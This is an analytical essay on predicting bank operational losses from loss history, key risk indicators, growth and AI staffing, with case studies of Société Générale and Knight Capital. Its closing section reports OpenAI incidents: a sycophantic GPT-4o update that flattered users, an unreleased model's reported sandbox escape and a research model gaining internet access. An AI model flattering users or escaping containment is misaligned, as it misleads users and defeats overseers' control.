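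As in 2016, frequency predicted later losses better than severity did. Curti and Migueis read their results as showing that a 1% rise in a bank's average number of losses went with 0.85% more in losses the next quarter, and a 1% rise in average severity with 0.39% more. The true gap is probably wider, because they measured severity in millions of dollars and added one before taking the logarithm. The median bank-quarter had an average loss of only about $0.2 million, and at that level a 1% rise in severity barely changes the logarithm and implies a rise in losses of under 0.1%. The adjustment hardly matters for frequency, because the counts are much larger than one, so doubling a bank's loss frequency, with everything else equal, goes with losses about 80% higher.

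Curti and Migueis also tried adding up to four years of loss history. For frequency, the most recent year contained nearly all the useful information. For severity, losses from two and three years before were more informative than the previous year's. They suggest that frequency changes little from year to year, so a rise soon becomes credible, while severity varies so much that only several bad years in a row reveal a change.

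### Which losses persist

Past losses predict later ones much better for some event types than for others. Curti and Migueis ran a separate regression for each of the seven types, predicting next quarter's losses from past losses of the same type.

| Event type | Rise in next quarter's losses for a 1% rise in past losses | Adjusted R² |
|---|---|---|
| External fraud | 0.79% | 0.761 |
| Employment practices and workplace safety | 0.68% | 0.774 |
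| Execution, delivery and process management | 0.66% | 0.754 |
| Internal fraud | 0.34% | 0.428 |
| Clients, products and business practices | 0.33% | 0.635 |
| Business disruption and system failures | 0.24% | 0.444 |
| Damage to physical assets | 0.10% (not significant) | 0.148 |

Past losses were weakest at predicting damage to physical assets. Storms and earthquakes cause much of this damage, and a bank's culture doesn't affect them. The weak result is in some ways reassuring, because if past losses had predicted this damage as well as other losses, the likely explanation would have been something other than weak controls, such as a flaw in how banks record losses. The number of past events still had some predictive value, but their total cost did not.

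The categories at the top of the table are routine failures that happen constantly, like card fraud and processing errors. The category with the largest losses, "clients, products and business practices", is further down, and its past totals were less than half as informative as those for external fraud. So past losses are a better guide to routine losses than to losses from scandals. Aggregate figures can hide differences between categories. ORX reported that its members' total losses in 2025 were the lowest in five years, yet the severity of technology and infrastructure failures nearly tripled.

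For system failures, banks with more severe past losses tended to have lower later losses. Curti and Migueis suggest that banks invest in their systems after a large outage. If so, loss records are a poor guide to future losses when people learn from past ones.

It is harder to tell whether many small failures signal a coming large one. *Operational risk patterns in New Zealand banking*, a case study of more than 5,000 incidents at one large bank between 2007 and 2023, attributes over half of them to human factors such as skipped procedures and poor training. Those incidents tended to be less severe. The study is descriptive and does not test any forecast, but it suggests that the causes of most incidents may differ from the causes of most of the money lost.

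### What other banks' losses add

A bank might learn about a new kind of card fraud from a rise in cases at its competitors before it has any itself. To test this, Curti and Migueis calculated the loss experience of all the other banks in the sample, scaled by their assets, and used it alongside each bank's own history to predict its losses. A 1% rise in other banks' loss frequency was associated with 0.59% higher losses at the bank itself, but the average size of other banks' losses made no detectable difference. Curti and Migueis see these results as a reason for firms to keep and expand data sharing, and for regulators to publish aggregate loss trends.

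The evidence is weaker than the 0.59% figure suggests. The p-value was 0.049, just under the usual limit of 0.05, and adjusted R² rose only from 0.778 to 0.779. The Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a good fit and penalises extra variables, became slightly worse. The link with other banks' frequency disappeared when the regression left out the bank's own history. A version that used total losses gave stronger evidence. A 1% rise in other banks' total losses went with a 0.23% rise at the bank, and the criterion improved.

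A stronger argument for pooling, which does not depend on this result, is that nobody could have estimated any of these relationships without data from dozens of banks. No single bank could have learned from its own sixty quarters that the number of its past losses predicts later losses better than their size does, or how many losses to expect at a bank as big as itself.

Banks may also share slow-acting causes of loss. Aldasoro and colleagues found that credit booms and unusually low central bank interest rates led to larger operational losses later. Much of the mis-selling behind the losses of the 2010s happened before the 2007–9 crisis, but banks booked the cost years afterwards, so a forecaster looking only at losses on the books in 2006 would have seen little of it.

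### How far the evidence goes

In the later study, past losses added little explanatory power once the model included a constant for each bank and each quarter. With these fixed effects, the controls alone reached an adjusted R² of 0.780, and adding frequency and severity raised it only to 0.797. The effect of past totals fell from 0.51% to 0.18%, and severity was no longer significant, but the effect of frequency hardly changed, at 0.78%. So most of what loss history adds is knowledge of which banks are persistently worse than others of their size. A forecaster still needs that history because the constants are estimated from each bank's losses over the whole period, including quarters after the forecast date.

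The main regressions also use information that no forecaster would have had. They assign each loss to the quarter in which it occurred, but banks take more than a year on average to discover a loss and book it. Many of the losses counted as past were therefore still unknown at the end of the quarter. Curti and Migueis repeated the analysis with accounting dates, and loss history still raised the adjusted R², from 0.689 to 0.767. That version is the fairer test of a forecast, but one lawsuit can produce payments in several quarters, so its earlier payments can appear to predict its later ones.

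Neither study includes an out-of-sample test, which checks a forecast against data not used to build it. One could fit the regression to the years up to 2012, forecast each later quarter from figures available at the time, and compare the errors with those from a regression on size alone. With over a thousand observations and about ten variables, overfitting is probably a small worry. The greater danger is that the relationship itself changes, as it may have when the mortgage settlements came. Curti and Migueis remark that studies of model performance were common for credit and market risk but lacking for operational risk.

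Both studies examine losses far less extreme than those that worried the Basel Committee. The 2016 study concerns a loss that a bank exceeds once in twenty years. About eleven of the 220 bank-years in its regression with controls exceed that loss, whereas the expected number at the AMA's 99.9% level is 0.2. The later study examines the 95th percentile of quarterly losses, which a bank would exceed about once in five years. At that level, a 1% rise in frequency went with a 0.89% rise in losses and a 1% rise in severity with a 0.98% rise, although the severity estimate was borderline. Curti and Migueis found that their estimates became markedly less precise at higher percentiles.

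The sample also consists of banks that survived to take part in the Federal Reserve's stress tests, plus some firms they had bought, such as the mortgage lender Countrywide. It would not include a bank that an operational loss destroyed outright, as happened to Barings, so it has the least data on the failures that supervisors most want to prevent.

A good predictor can also stop working once people have a reason to manipulate it. Curti and Migueis warned in 2016 that if regulators based capital on the number of losses, banks could merge several losses into one event to lower the count. ORX's rule about common causes limits this, but the bank still has to decide what the cause was. The Basel formula avoids the problem by using the average yearly total of losses. That measure predicted poorly in the 2016 study once the regression allowed for size, but did considerably better in the later study.

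The current American rule bases operational risk capital partly on each bank's own losses, but the 2026 proposal would leave loss history out. It would set a bank's operational risk-weighted assets at 12.5 times a figure calculated from its financial statements (Holland & Knight, 2026), so two banks with the same income and assets would need the same operational risk capital. If one had twice as many past losses as the other, Curti and Migueis's estimate implies it would lose about 80% more in the following quarter.

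## Do risk indicators predict bank losses?

Past losses help to predict later ones, mostly because some banks persistently have worse losses than others of their size. Banks also track key risk indicators (KRIs) because a loss record cannot reveal a weakness that has not yet caused a loss. *Should the advanced measurement approach be replaced with the standardized measurement approach* (2016) distinguishes KRIs, which measure risk factors, from performance indicators, which measure whether the business is meeting its targets, and control indicators, which measure whether safeguards work. Missed targets can point to a risk, and a failed test of a key control always does. There is very little published evidence on whether any of these measures changes before losses do.

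### An index of thirty indicators

Kim and Won ran the most direct public test. They combined their thirty common KRIs, recorded monthly at six large Korean banks from January 2007 to June 2010, into one index. They chose KRIs that covered an important type of operational risk, seemed likely to change before losses did, and were available every month from the banks' own systems. They also roughly matched the mix of KRIs to the mix of past loss events. Thirteen KRIs concern fraud, ten execution and processing, four clients and products, two system failures, and one employment (the number of employees on sick leave). None concerns damage to physical assets, which had cost these banks little.

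Many of the thirty indicators count small irregularities that careless or dishonest staff might leave behind. One counts foreign exchange transactions that staff cancelled and redid on the same day, for the same customer and amount, at a different rate. Another counts items of loan collateral with expired fire insurance. There is also a count of new fund customers over seventy, presumably because banks may sell unsuitable products to older people.

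Kim and Won built the index in four steps:

1. Divide most of the KRIs by a measure of the bank's business, such as its deposits or loans.
2. Pool the monthly values of each KRI from all six banks, and rate every value from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) by its place in the pool.
3. Average a bank's thirty ratings for the month to get that bank's score.
4. Average the six banks' scores to get the index for the industry.

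One key risk indicator (KRI) is the number of large withdrawals that staff allowed without the usual identity checks. The average was 22.5 per trillion won of deposits, with a standard deviation of about 10.8. Under the rating rule that worked best, a bank with 35 per trillion won gets a 5 because it is more than one standard deviation above the average. A bank with 30 gets a 4, and a bank with 20 gets a 3. All thirty KRIs have equal weight.

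Kim and Won then compared the index with the number of losses above 10 million won (roughly $10,000) that the six banks had each month. The index was only weakly correlated with the number of losses in the same month, and most strongly correlated with the number six months later (0.53). A regression of loss counts on the index six months earlier had an adjusted R² of 35%. A rise of 0.1 in the index, equivalent to 18 of its 180 ratings each getting one point worse, went with about two more losses a month. Two other rating rules gave adjusted R² values of 33% and 31%.

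The correlation of 0.53 does not match the 35%, because R² in a regression with one predictor is the square of the correlation, which here is 0.28. The adjusted figure should be slightly lower, at about 0.26. Kim and Won do not explain the difference. They may have calculated the two figures over different months, but it seems safer to assume the index accounted for about a quarter of the variation in loss counts.

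### Why the six-month lead may not be real

The data cover 42 months, so a six-month lead leaves at most 36 pairs of values. Kim and Won also chose six months because it fitted best, without a theory that predicted that lead. Some lead will always fit best, even when an indicator is unrelated to losses.

A bigger problem is that both series seem to contain a unit root, which means they wander without returning to a fixed level. Two unrelated series of this kind often appear to be related. If both are pure random walks, their correlation will be above 0.53 or below -0.53 about a third of the time. Kim and Won argue that two wandering series should stay close together if they are really connected. They fitted a second model to check this and estimated that about 81% of any gap between the two closes within a month (t = 4.5). This is some evidence against a coincidence, but it comes from the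 same 42 months and the same chosen lead.

Those months also include the financial crisis. The index fell after Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, and fell fastest in the first half of 2009. Kim and Won suggest it fell because banks were managing operational risk more tightly and supervisors were watching them more closely. If loss counts then fell for another reason, such as a drop in business volume, the index would seem to have predicted the decline even if it had no predictive value. Monthly values within one long decline are not independent, so a decline in both series is closer to one observation than to a dozen.

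Kim and Won did not test their index out of sample. The rating for January 2007 depends on where that month's value falls among all the values up to June 2010, so nobody could have calculated it at the time. A fair test would set the rating rules and the lead time from the early months and then forecast the later ones, but 42 months of data are hardly enough to split in two. Kim and Won write that it may be too early to judge how useful the index is.

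Even if the index reliably led losses, it would be of limited use, because it predicts the number of losses and not the amount lost, which depends mostly on a few very large ones. The test also covers the industry as a whole, so a supervisor could learn from the index that a bad half-year was coming, but not at which bank. Kim and Won compared the banks' scores and noticed that the bank with the worst average score had more loans to small and medium-sized businesses, but they did not report whether banks with worse scores went on to have more losses.

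It is also unclear whether a rise in a KRI is always a bad sign. One of the thirty is the number of suspicious transactions a bank reports to the Financial Intelligence Unit, which looks into money laundering. More reports could mean that the bank has more criminal customers or that its staff are more alert. The rating rules treat a high number as bad in both cases.

### Risk management scores and supervisors' findings

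Curti and Migueis tested two other measures with far more data, and had past losses to compare them with. One was a risk management index that Ellul and Yerramilli published in 2013, which combines seven measures of how strong and independent a bank's risk function is, such as whether one officer is responsible for managing risk across the whole company. The index was available only for some of the banks and only up to 2013, which left 530 quarterly observations.

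The index did not significantly predict the next quarter's losses once the regression included the bank's size and other financial characteristics. Adding the index raised the adjusted R² from 0.712 to 0.716. Adding the frequency and severity of past losses instead raised it to 0.785, and including the index as well made no difference. This is probably because the index describes how a bank organises its risk function, and a bank can appoint a senior risk officer without changing what happens in its branches.

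The other measure was the number of supervisory findings open at the start of each quarter. Federal Reserve examiners issue a finding when a bank's processes for operational risk do not meet regulatory requirements. Curti and Migueis had 1,046 observations, with an average of 4.6 open findings, but at least half of the observations had one or none. The number of open findings was not a significant predictor when the regression left out past losses (p = 0.18), but it was when the regression included them (p = 0.013).

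The estimated effect of findings was nearly the same in both regressions, but this modest effect became detectable once past losses explained much of the variation in losses. It is small compared with the effect of past losses. A bank with three open findings instead of one could expect about 8% higher losses the next quarter, while a bank with twice as many past losses could expect about 80% higher losses. Findings added only 0.002 to the adjusted R².

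A count of findings is also hard to interpret. Examiners may open a finding because of a recent loss, which would make findings look more predictive than they are. But the bank then has to fix the problem, which would make findings look less predictive.

Supervisors' overall judgements also seem somewhat informative. Curti and Migueis report that Abdymomunov and Mihov (2019) found that operational risk at large US banks was related to regulators' assessments of their risk management. Examiners can inspect a bank's records and question its staff, so their assessments probably reflect more than an index of how the risk function is organised. They can also see the bank's losses, so their assessments may partly repeat information that a forecaster already has.

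### Growth and complexity

A bank that expands quickly may outgrow its controls. Staff may have short-term incentives to sell unsuitable products, managers have more to oversee, and a merger requires the bank to combine two sets of computer systems and employees. *Haste Makes Waste* (Frame, McLemore and Mihov, 2020) tested the effect of growth with 376,443 loss events at 38 large US banks between 2001 and 2018. It related each quarter's losses, as a share of assets, to the bank's asset growth over the year to the previous quarter, and compared each bank's periods of faster growth with its own slower ones.

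Bank growth one standard deviation higher, or about 17 percentage points, was associated with 23.8% higher losses per dollar of assets. For an average bank with $100 billion in assets, that would add $5.7 million to quarterly losses of about $24 million. The effect came entirely from expansion, since losses did not fall significantly when banks shrank. Growth through mergers had about one and a half times the effect of other growth. Most of the extra losses were in the category of clients, products and business practices.

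Faster growth was also associated with 6% to 8% more very large losses. Banks that grew faster in 2005 and 2006 lost more during the 2007–9 crisis. A one-standard-deviation increase in growth over those two years was associated with extra crisis losses equal to 87% of the average loss level, although this result was significant only at the 10% level and rests on one crisis. If it is right, growth can signal a problem years in advance, much earlier than the Korean index was claimed to.

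Still, the simple correlation between growth and losses as a share of assets was only 0.11, so growth alone accounts for about 1% of the variation. Growth is a reason to watch a bank more closely, but a supervisor could not use it to predict which quarter will have high losses.

Size and complexity change even more slowly. Curti, Mihov and Frame (2018), in *Are the Largest Banking Organizations Operationally More Risky?*, found that the very largest US banks have higher operational losses per dollar of assets than other large banks, and more frequent extreme losses. They suggest complexity, innovation and the expectation of a government rescue as possible reasons. Frame and colleagues report that Chernobai, Ozdagli and Wang found more operational risk at banks that expanded into non-banking activities. These findings help in comparing banks, but a supervisor already knows which banks are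 large and complicated.

Some of these relationships may hold only in certain countries. In *The Determinants of Operational Losses*, Chernobai, Jorion and Yu used 24 years of publicly reported American losses and found that size, borrowing, share price volatility, profitability and the number of employees were all highly significant. In *Business Environmental Determinants of Operational Risk in German Speaking Countries*, Prokop and Pakhchanyan studied 607 publicly reported losses at 316 financial institutions. They confirmed that larger firms lose more and found that aggressive growth went with higher losses from external fraud, but many of the predictors that had worked elsewhere were not significant. Public reports miss most losses, so some of the differences between the two studies may come from what newspapers chose to cover.

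Economic conditions are also an unreliable guide to losses. *Using correlation to model op risk losses may be unsafe* reports that Peter Mitic found techniques for linking losses to economic factors gave wide error margins and sometimes contradictory results.

### Banks with more AI staff

One risk indicator is how much a bank invests in AI. *AI and Operational Losses* (McLemore and Mihov, 2025) examines whether banks that invest more in AI have higher or lower operational losses. AI can lower losses by catching fraud and reducing human error, but it can also raise them by making biased lending decisions, giving criminals new ways into bank systems, or failing when connected to old computer systems.

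Their data cover 259,408 loss events at 36 large US banks from 2010 to 2018. They measured AI investment by the share of a bank's US employees with AI skills, which Babina and colleagues had estimated from online résumés. Babina and colleagues first used job advertisements to find out which skills employers list alongside terms such as machine learning. An employee counts as AI-skilled if one of the most closely associated terms appears in their job title, job description, patents, publications or awards. The average share was 0.065, presumably a percentage, which would mean about 65 AI-skilled employees per 100,000. The share was zero in at least a quarter of the observations.

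A share one standard deviation higher went with 24% more in quarterly operational losses per dollar of assets. For the median bank, with $174 billion in assets, that is about $12 million a quarter. McLemore and Mihov repeated the regression for each event type. Their estimates imply the following changes in quarterly losses for every $1 billion of assets:

| Event type | Change in losses for one standard deviation more AI staff | p-value |
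|---|---|---|
| Clients, products and business practices | +$24,000 | 0.047 |
| External fraud | +$17,000 | 0.005 |
| Execution, delivery and process management | +$15,000 | 0.176 |
| Internal fraud | +$13,000 | 0.313 |
| Business disruption and system failures | +$700 | 0.086 |
| Damage to physical assets | −$300 | 0.294 |
| Employment practices and workplace safety | −$700 | 0.161 |

McLemore and Mihov attribute the effect to external fraud, client-related losses and system failures because those estimates are statistically significant. But system failures make up only about 1% of the extra losses. Processing errors and internal fraud make up about 40%, although the estimates for these two categories are too uncertain to rule out zero. The results therefore only partly support the idea that AI causes particular kinds of failure.

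A one-standard-deviation increase in a bank's share of AI staff was also associated with 22% to 30% more very large loss events, depending on how McLemore and Mihov defined them. The largest 1% of events account for about 84% of the estimated effect on total losses, which is close to their share of all losses. However, the regression explains little of the variation, with an adjusted R² of 0.07. Like growth, a bank's share of AI staff might help to estimate its average losses, but it would be a poor predictor of the bank's losses next quarter.

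The link could arise without AI causing any losses. A bank might hire AI specialists because it has had losses, or a risk-taking bank might have both more AI and more losses. To deal with this, McLemore and Mihov used an instrument, a variable that should affect losses only by changing how much a bank invests in AI. Their instrument was the share of a bank's science and engineering staff in 2010 who had graduated from universities already strong in AI research. Companies tend to keep recruiting from the same universities, and few businesses were interested in AI before about 2012. A bank's recruiting habits in 2010 should therefore have made AI specialists easier to hire later, without being a response to its later losses.

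The instrumented estimate was about twice as large as the original, and it remained significant when McLemore and Mihov controlled for earlier losses, regional labour markets and links to universities strong in other computer science. This strengthens the case that AI investment contributed to the losses, but the assumption behind the instrument is hard to prove. For example, banks that hired from leading research universities may have had more complicated trading businesses, which could produce larger losses whether or not the bank used AI. The original estimate also fell from 24% to about 16% when the regression included a constant for each bank.

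McLemore and Mihov found that losses rose about one year after a bank increased its AI staff, with no significant effect after that. They conclude that the extra risk is probably temporary, lasting while banks connect new systems to old ones and employees learn to use them. They also found no significant rise in losses before the hiring increased. That result is less clear than they suggest, because one estimate for the year before the increase was fairly large, with a p-value of 0.107.

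Risk controls seem to have made a large difference. McLemore and Mihov used the same risk management index that had added little to Curti and Migueis's regressions. More AI staff went with higher losses at banks below the median on this index, and with lower losses at banks above it. So the strength of a bank's risk function may matter most when the bank is introducing something new, even if it is a weak predictor in general. The sample was small because the index covered only 17 of the 36 banks. The index also ended in 2013, so McLemore and Mihov assumed that each bank's score stayed the same until 2018.

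The study compares total losses at banks with more and fewer AI specialists, but does not identify specific losses that AI systems caused. Its data end before large language models came into wide use. At that time, banks mostly built AI systems for particular tasks with their own specialists. A bank that now gives its whole workforce an outside developer's model might hire almost no AI specialists, so the same measure would probably miss most of its use of AI. The finding that losses rose in the year after a change, and mainly where risk management was weak, may last longer.

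### Tests inside firms

The best-supported measures, such as growth and AI staff, describe a whole bank, so we can learn little from them about the hundreds of detailed KRIs that managers look at every month. Banks have the indicators and loss records needed to test one against the other, but almost none has published the results. Kim and Won appear to have published the only test of a common set of KRIs against later losses at several banks. *Operational risk patterns in New Zealand banking* describes even ordinary incident records as scarce in earlier research.

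Some banks may have run such tests privately. *Predictive Key Risk Indicator Identification Process Using Quantitative Methods*, a patent application, describes choosing KRIs with correlation tests and regressions. *New KRI project kicked off by ABA* reported that the American Bankers Association, a trade group, had set up a working group that hoped to validate KRIs against its members' loss data. The group does not seem to have published any findings. In *Firms seek to improve use of key risk indicators*, Niels Kaas, who worked in operational risk, warned that having an interesting indicator in mind "doesn't mean your data will support it".

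People in the industry have long doubted the indicators. Richard Cech, a senior US bank examiner, said that banks' key risk indicators (KRIs) often fail to give a true picture of their exposures, according to *Fed examiner calls on banks to rethink KRIs*. The article adds that most banks do not explicitly link their KRIs to the risks they have identified. Andersen, Häger and Vormeland explain in *Causal analysis of operational risk for deriving effective key risk indicators* that banks typically derive KRIs from figures they already have, and often make up for weak indicators by tracking more of them.

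The more indicators a bank tests, the more will appear to predict losses by chance. If a bank tracked 193 KRIs, the Korean average, and all of them were useless, about ten would appear to predict losses at the usual 5% level. Trying several lead times for each one, as Kim and Won did with their index, would produce more false positives. A bank could guard against this by checking the successful indicators on later data, but it might have to wait years for enough losses.

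Andersen and colleagues argue that frequent small events and rare severe ones can share causes, which would help with the shortage of large losses. If so, a bank could monitor those causes directly, or use a rise in small events, which are common enough to count, as a sign that a severe one has become more likely. This will not hold for every kind of loss. At the New Zealand bank, human error caused most incidents, but those incidents tended to be less severe.

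*Modernising operational risk management in financial institutions via data-driven causal factors analysis* (Cornwell, Bilson and colleagues, 2023) describes one of the most careful tests of this kind. The researchers published their plan before running the analysis, which prevents them from reporting only the methods that worked. They used data from an Australian insurer's call centre, which checks a random sample of each adviser's calls every month. Between January 2019 and June 2021, 13,562 audits found 3,227 incidents in which an adviser broke a rule. The researchers planned to link these incidents to 31 facts about the company's operations, such as characteristics of the adviser and the part of the organisation, and to estimate how each one changes the chance of an incident.

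This design avoids two problems that affect most loss records. The insurer finds incidents by checking calls at random, so the count does not depend on whether anyone reported them. The data also include calls in which nothing went wrong. Cornwell and colleagues point out that many earlier studies looked only at loss events. An indicator that was high before every loss does not help predict losses if it was just as high the rest of the time, and an analyst who has data only on loss events cannot check whether it was.

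The plan is also to build the model on a random 70% of the records and test it on the other 30%. This would show whether the model works on other calls from the same period, probably including calls by the same advisers, but not whether it can forecast next year's incidents. Testing that would require building the model on the earliest records and checking it against the latest. The 2023 report contains no results, and the incidents are rule violations, most of which may never cost the insurer anything.

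An AI company could copy much of this design. It could review a random sample of conversations, record whether each one contained a failure, and link the results to facts about the user, the task and the model version. It would have far more data than any bank has about large losses. But like the insurer, it would be measuring small failures, and would still need evidence that these become more common before serious failures occur.

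### When managers judge staff by an indicator

In most of the studies above, people had little reason to change the indicator itself, but they have more reason to do so when a manager's bonus or a supervisor's opinion depends on it.

Suppose a bank has 100 branches, ten of which have weak controls, and it investigates any branch with more than 20 complaints a month. Eight of the ten weak branches exceed the limit, as do nine of the 90 sound ones, so the bank finds a real problem at nearly half of the 17 branches it investigates. Then it starts to cut the bonuses of managers whose branches exceed the limit. Managers of weak branches have the most to lose, so some of them settle complaints informally or leave them out of the system. Now only three weak branches exceed the limit, along with the same nine sound ones. The bank finds a problem at a quarter of the branches it investigates and misses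 seven of the ten weak ones. Recorded complaints have fallen, so the bank appears to be getting safer.

People often call this Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. It can happen without anyone lying, because staff may work hard to reduce the problem that managers count and neglect one that nobody counts. If a bank rewards branches for renewing fire insurance on loan collateral, they will probably renew more of it, but the renewal indicator, which used to reflect general carelessness, will then show only whether the insurance is up to date.

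At Wells Fargo, a large American bank, the pressure went much further. The bank set aggressive targets for selling more products to existing customers, and employees opened as many as 2.1 million accounts without customers' knowledge, according to Frame and colleagues. Under those targets, a high number of accounts per customer could be a sign of fraud, though it would normally suggest that customers like the bank. Wells Fargo later agreed to pay $3 billion in penalties, and the Federal Reserve stopped it from growing beyond its 2017 size until June 2025, according to McLemore and Mihov.

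Kim and Won proposed their index as a tool for supervisors to rank banks and decide which ones to examine. The banks supplied the data, and some of the thirty KRIs would be easy to lower on paper. For example, staff could record a withdrawal made without identity checks as an ordinary one. Even if the six-month lead was real between 2007 and 2010, it might have disappeared once banks knew that a high score would bring an inspection.

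A bank or supervisor can reduce this problem by using measures that the people being judged cannot easily change. The insurer's random audits are one example, because advisers do not choose which calls the company checks. Asset growth is another, since a bank would have to falsify its accounts to hide it. Keeping the formula private or changing the indicators from time to time also helps, although changing them breaks the long data series needed to test prediction.

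An indicator can also stop predicting losses because the bank acts on it. If complaints rise at a branch and the bank fixes the cause, the loss never happens. An analyst who later compares complaints with losses will find no connection and may conclude that complaints don't predict losses. The same problem would arise at an AI company that withdrew a model whenever its failure rate rose. The analyst could record each intervention and compare similar warnings that did and did not lead to one. Ignoring some warnings at random would give the cleanest comparison, which a bank might accept for late paperwork but not for suspected fraud.

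## Warnings found after large failures

Published tests give KRIs modest support at best. A more familiar argument for them comes from disaster investigations, which usually find warnings that somebody saw and did not act on. But investigators start from a failure and work backwards, so they rarely learn how often the same warnings appeared without a failure following.

### Société Générale, 2008

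In January 2008 the French bank Société Générale lost €4.9 billion because of one trader, Jérôme Kerviel. His job was to trade and hedge warrants, a product that lets clients bet on share prices. From 2005 he also made large unauthorised bets and entered fictitious trades to make them look hedged. *Mission Green* (2008), the bank's inspection report, puts his position on 18 January 2008 at €49 billion. Closing it cost €6.4 billion, partly offset by €1.5 billion in hidden profits from 2007.

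The inspectors went back through the bank's e-mails and counted 74 alerts between June 2006 and January 2008. They defined an alert as any e-mail exchange about Kerviel's trades that involved control staff and revealed an anomaly. They linked 39 of the alerts directly to the fraud and 25 indirectly, and found no link for the other ten.

| Who raised the alerts | Number | What they noticed | What they did |
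|---|---|---|---|
| Market risk team | 25 | Breached limits, sudden rises in risk | Blamed recurring problems with recording trades, told Kerviel and his managers, and made sure the figures returned to normal |
| Staff checking trade records | 16 | Missing counterparties and broker names, inconsistent details | Followed procedures, but did not verify Kerviel's answers or tell their own managers |
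| Staff comparing the trading desk's figures with the accounts | 13 | Gaps of up to hundreds of millions of euros | Accepted his explanations, and managers who heard about the gaps did not react |
| Accountants reviewing balances | 7 | Swings of billions of euros | Checked only that other internal data explained the balances |
| Settlement, group accounts, counterparty risk and others | 13 | Mismatched trades, high broker fees, very large exposures | Mostly accepted a correction or an explanation; one alert led to the discovery |

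One of the anomalies was a fictitious trade with a maturity date on a Saturday. Another fictitious trade, worth €7 billion on paper, named a counterparty that did not exist. When staff asked questions, Kerviel lied, cancelled or changed the trade, or sent one of seven forged e-mails. Eurex, a derivatives exchange, also wrote to the bank twice in November 2007. It mentioned in one question that Kerviel had bought futures worth nearly €1.2 billion in two hours, but his manager did not react.

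Kerviel's managers also had warnings. His declared trading income rose sixfold in 2007, to €43 million, and none of them asked for a detailed examination. They urged him four times to take holiday and accepted his excuses for not taking it. His desk's manager left in January 2007 and was not replaced until April, by which time Kerviel's hidden futures position was about €5.5 billion.

Two teams came across the same eight fictitious trades in January 2008, but only one team uncovered the fraud. On 7 January the counterparty risk team saw an enormous exposure to a single broker and suspected a data error. The employee who asked Kerviel about it later admitted that she had not understood his answer. He cancelled the trades, and the team closed the matter on 10 January. Five days later, accountants calculating the bank's capital requirement found the trades in older data. They did not understand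 his explanations either, but they kept asking and demanded documents. On 19 January the bank contacted the firm that Kerviel had by then named as his real counterparty and discovered that the trades were fictitious.

The total of 74 depends on choices the inspectors made after they knew about the fraud. One of the 39 direct alerts is a question from Kerviel himself about why his brokerage commissions were so high. Another concerns a suspicious booking that the inspectors could not link to his hidden position. They included it because the technique could have been used for fraud.

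### Knight Capital, 2012

Knight Capital, an American trading firm, lost more than $460 million because of a software failure on 1 August 2012. According to the SEC (2013), the US securities regulator, the software that sent Knight's orders to the market still contained an unused function that a 2005 code change had made defective. In late July 2012 the firm installed new code incorrectly, which caused certain orders to trigger the old function. In the first 45 minutes of trading on 1 August, the software sent more than four million orders while processing 212 customer orders.

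Before the market opened that day, one of Knight's systems sent a group of staff 97 automated e-mails that mentioned the software and an error, but nobody acted on them. Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and according to a case summary on Mondaq, a legal news site, staff generally did not review them on receipt. The SEC considered the e-mails a missed opportunity to fix the problem. Knight paid a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

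A single faulty installation caused all 97 e-mails, so they amount to one warning. It also matters how many similar e-mails the same people received on other mornings. If they received dozens every day and the market then opened normally, ignoring them was an understandable habit, although Knight should never have let it develop.

### OpenAI, 2025 and 2026

AI developers have started to publish similar accounts of their own failures. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model that made it sycophantic, so that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company changed the model's instructions late on a Sunday as a stopgap and began restoring the previous version the next day.

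OpenAI later explained that its pre-release tests had generally looked good, and that the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but some of them were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but none of the tests that OpenAI used to decide on a release measured it. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, thought the company's biggest mistake was to trust automated tests and user trials over the testers' impressions.

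This criticism is easier to make afterwards. Testers probably have doubts about many updates that turn out fine, and a company that held back every update somebody disliked would release very few. To learn whether the testers' impressions deserved more weight, OpenAI would have to compare their comments on this update with those on earlier ones.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. Staff saw new kinds of failure that the company's tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access and built new tests based on those failures. In August the company paused some training for two weeks while it strengthened its research environments and monitoring, and it kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. Heath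 (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the pause followed an unreleased model's escape from its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it.

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models again from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November, covers this pause. By then, OpenAI had announced that it would no longer give frontier models internet access during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*).

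Unlike the staff at Société Générale and Knight, OpenAI acted on these warnings before any disaster. If a disaster happens later, investigators will probably call the events of 2026 obvious warnings. If none happens, some people will say the pauses prevented one and others will say there was never much danger. OpenAI also chose what to publish, so a developer that has reported no such failures may have had just as many.

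### Counting the years when nothing happened

Suppose that a certain warning, such as a run of unexplained limit breaches, precedes 90% of disasters. Suppose also that it appears in 10% of ordinary years, and that a bank has a disaster once in 1,000 years. In 10,000 years there will be about ten disasters, nine of them after a warning. The warning will also appear in 999 of the 9,990 ordinary years. Altogether 1,008 years contain the warning and nine of those end in disaster, so the chance of disaster after a warning is 9/1,008, or 0.9%. The same calculation in general form is Bayes' theorem:

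chance of disaster after a warning = (0.9 × 0.001) / (0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.999) ≈ 0.009

The warning does carry information, since it makes a disaster nine times as likely as in an average year. But a manager who took it as a prediction would be wrong 111 times for each time he was right. The result depends heavily on how often the warning appears in ordinary years:

| Share of ordinary years with the warning | Chance of disaster after a warning | False alarms for each disaster with a warning |
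|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1% | 999 |
| 50% | 0.2% | 555 |
| 10% | 0.9% | 111 |
| 1% | 8% | 11 |
| 0.1% | 47% | 1 |

Investigators who studied only the ten disasters would write the same report in all five cases, because in each case they would find the warning in nine of the ten.

The chance of disaster after a warning also depends on how rare disasters are. If they struck once in 20 years and the warning still appeared in 10% of ordinary years, a warning would mean a 32% chance of disaster. Nobody knows the rate for AI disasters, so two people could agree about everything that happened at OpenAI in 2026 and still disagree about how alarming it was.

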